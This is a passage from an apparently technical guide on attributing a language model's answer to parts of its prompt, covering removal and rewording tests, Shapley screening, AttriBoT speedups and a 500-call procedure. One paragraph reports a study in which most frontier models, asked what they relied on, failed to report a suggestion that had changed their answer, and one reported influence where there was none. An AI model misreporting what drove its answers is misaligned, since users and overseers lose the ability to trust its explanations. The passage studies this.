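The claim that a model gave its answer because of one piece is about the complete prompt, so the evidence has to come from changing that prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) use a removal test for pieces that point to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. They first check that the model gives the suggested answer when the piece is present. Then they remove the piece and sample four more answers. They call the piece influential if at most one answer matches the suggestion and non-influential if three or four match. If two match, they leave the piece unscored.

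The test distinguishes answers that depend on a user's suggestion from answers that only agree with it. A model that repeats the suggestion may have given the same answer without it.

Four answers are enough for labelling thousands of training examples but too few for a claim about one prompt. If a model gives the suggested answer half the time without the piece, there is still a 31% chance that at most one of four answers will match. The chance that at most five of 20 will match is only 2%. If the model's probabilities are available, two calls are enough to measure the effect without this sampling noise.

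Asking the model what it relied on takes even fewer calls but is no substitute for attribution. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models, and nine of them reported a suggestion's influence in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini reported it in 71% of such cases, but it also reported an influence in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. Training four open models on the results of removal tests made them much better at distinguishing the two kinds of cases.

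Removing a piece of the context tests whether it is necessary for the answer, and giving the model that piece without the rest of the context tests whether it is sufficient. Trinh and colleagues measured both for the top-ranked passages of several attribution methods. With Llama 3 8B, the top passage chosen by TokenShapley, a method that combines Shapley-style scores with retrieval, recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage lost only 6% of the gain. Trinh and colleagues explain that in such cases the other passages can supply the same information.

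Rewording a sentence is often more informative than removing it. If a prompt says that the train leaves at 9:40, one can change the time to 10:15. If the model then answers 10:15, it took the time from that sentence. The edited prompt is also still an ordinary question, so it avoids the doubts about prompts with many pieces removed.

### Cheaper leave-one-out estimates

Removing every piece in turn takes one call per piece, which on a long prompt is more than many users can afford. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways to reduce the computation:

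- *Caching.* Prompts that differ only after a certain point share all the computation before it. Reusing this work saves about half the operations in theory and made the calculation 1.6 times as fast in practice.
- *Removing groups first.* The program removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and then removes single sentences from the paragraphs it kept. On questions from HotpotQA, a paragraph's effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' effects.
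- *A smaller model.* Effects measured on Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answer.
- *Pruning.* The small model selects candidates, and the large model measures only those. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-ranked pieces included 85% of the pieces with unusually large effects on the large model.

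Together, these methods can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, removing 20 passages one at a time, and then the 100 tokens in the two highest-scoring passages, takes 122 calls, compared with 1,001 for removing every token separately.

The token effects then describe a shortened prompt that contains only those two passages. If a discarded passage repeated a fact, the remaining copy will look more necessary than it was in the complete prompt. Liu and colleagues' method also requires the model's probabilities.

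*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that slightly weakens all the pieces of a prompt in random combinations and uses the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of removing each one. The paper proves that the number of calls needed for a given accuracy stops growing with prompt length, provided the model's response to partial weakening is smooth enough.

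The method requires access to the model's internals, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary one. The test was small, using a model with one billion parameters and 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues measured that passage directly and estimated only the others. They note that removing each passage in turn may be faster for such a short list.

### A procedure for 500 calls

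The following plan is for a 1,000-token prompt and a model whose probabilities are available. It combines Shapley screening with direct tests. Removing each of 20 passages in turn would take only 20 calls but would miss a fact that appears in two of them.

1. Choose the payoff, such as the log-odds of the model's original answer. Divide the context into 20 passages of about 50 tokens and keep the question and answer instruction in every prompt. Record the payoffs with all the passages and with none (2 calls).
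2. Estimate the passages' Shapley values with KernelSHAP (160 calls).
3. Repeat the estimate with a different random seed (160 calls). Choose the leading passage from the first run and take its credit from the second, so that the estimate isn't inflated by the selection.
4. Remove the leading passage from the complete prompt, show it without the other passages, and try ten rewordings (12 calls).
5. Remove 99 random stretches of the same length from the rest of the context, one at a time (99 calls).
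6. Remove up to 20 sentences or phrases of the leading passage, one at a time (20 calls).
7. Use the remaining 47 calls to repeat the most important prompts if the payoffs vary, or to test a second passage.

With residuals of 0.5 log-odds, each screening run has a standard error of about 0.11. A passage worth 1 log-odds unit will stand out in both runs. If the two runs rank different passages first, neither ranking is reliable enough to identify the top passage, but one can still test both passages directly.

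The random stretches in step 5 show how much any deletion of that length disturbs the answer. If removing the leading passage has a larger effect than removing any of the 99 stretches, it ranks first out of 100, which a randomly chosen stretch would do 1% of the time. Many of the stretches will begin or end mid-sentence and may disturb the model more for that reason, which makes the comparison stricter.

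If a passage has a large Shapley value but removing it changes little, another passage may contain the same information. Testing this takes one more call, with both passages removed. The screening can also give little credit to a passage that the complete prompt depends on. If that matters for a prompt, 19 of the spare calls are enough to remove each of the other passages one at a time.

Step 6 narrows the result from a passage to a phrase by selecting the phrase with the largest removal effect. If answers to the same prompt vary, comparing that phrase with random ones requires new answers, because using the same answers to select and test the phrase would bias the comparison in its favor.

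### Tests with a planted cause

A procedure like this is easier to trust if it has found a cause that the user planted. The user can insert a sentence that changes the answer, confirm the change directly, and check whether the screening ranks that sentence first. A few prompts of the same kind are enough to validate the settings, so the test doesn't have to use some of every prompt's 500 calls.

A planted cause also helps to interpret a bad result. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, point out that when attributions have almost no correlation with measured effects, the attribution may be wrong or the test may be too insensitive to detect a correct one. They studied internal features of GPT-2 Small instead of pieces of a prompt, and compared pairs of sentences that differed only in an added or deleted expression of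 sentiment.

The payoff moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs with a deletion and 70% of those with an addition. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score for how well the attributions identified the changed features was 0.79 for additions and only 0.52 for deletions. A planted test should therefore include both kinds of edit.

Agreement with a second attribution method may not confirm that an attribution is correct. In the same experiments, the attributions from several methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the effects of changing the features directly.

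### What to report

Mohammadi states the players, reference, scale and uncertainty with every division of credit. For an attribution from a small budget, readers also need to know how the author found the piece being discussed. A useful report includes:

- the exact model version, its settings and the date of the calls
- the players and their number, what replaced absent text, and which parts of the prompt stayed fixed
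- the payoff and, if answers vary, the number of answers per coalition
- the estimator, software version, number of different coalitions and any limit on nonzero credits
- standard errors, and the agreement between at least two seeds
- whether the author named the piece before or after seeing the scores, and how many candidates there were
- the effect of removing or rewording the piece in the complete prompt, beside the effects of comparison pieces
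- the payoff of every coalition, so that others can recalculate the credits or split the data without new calls
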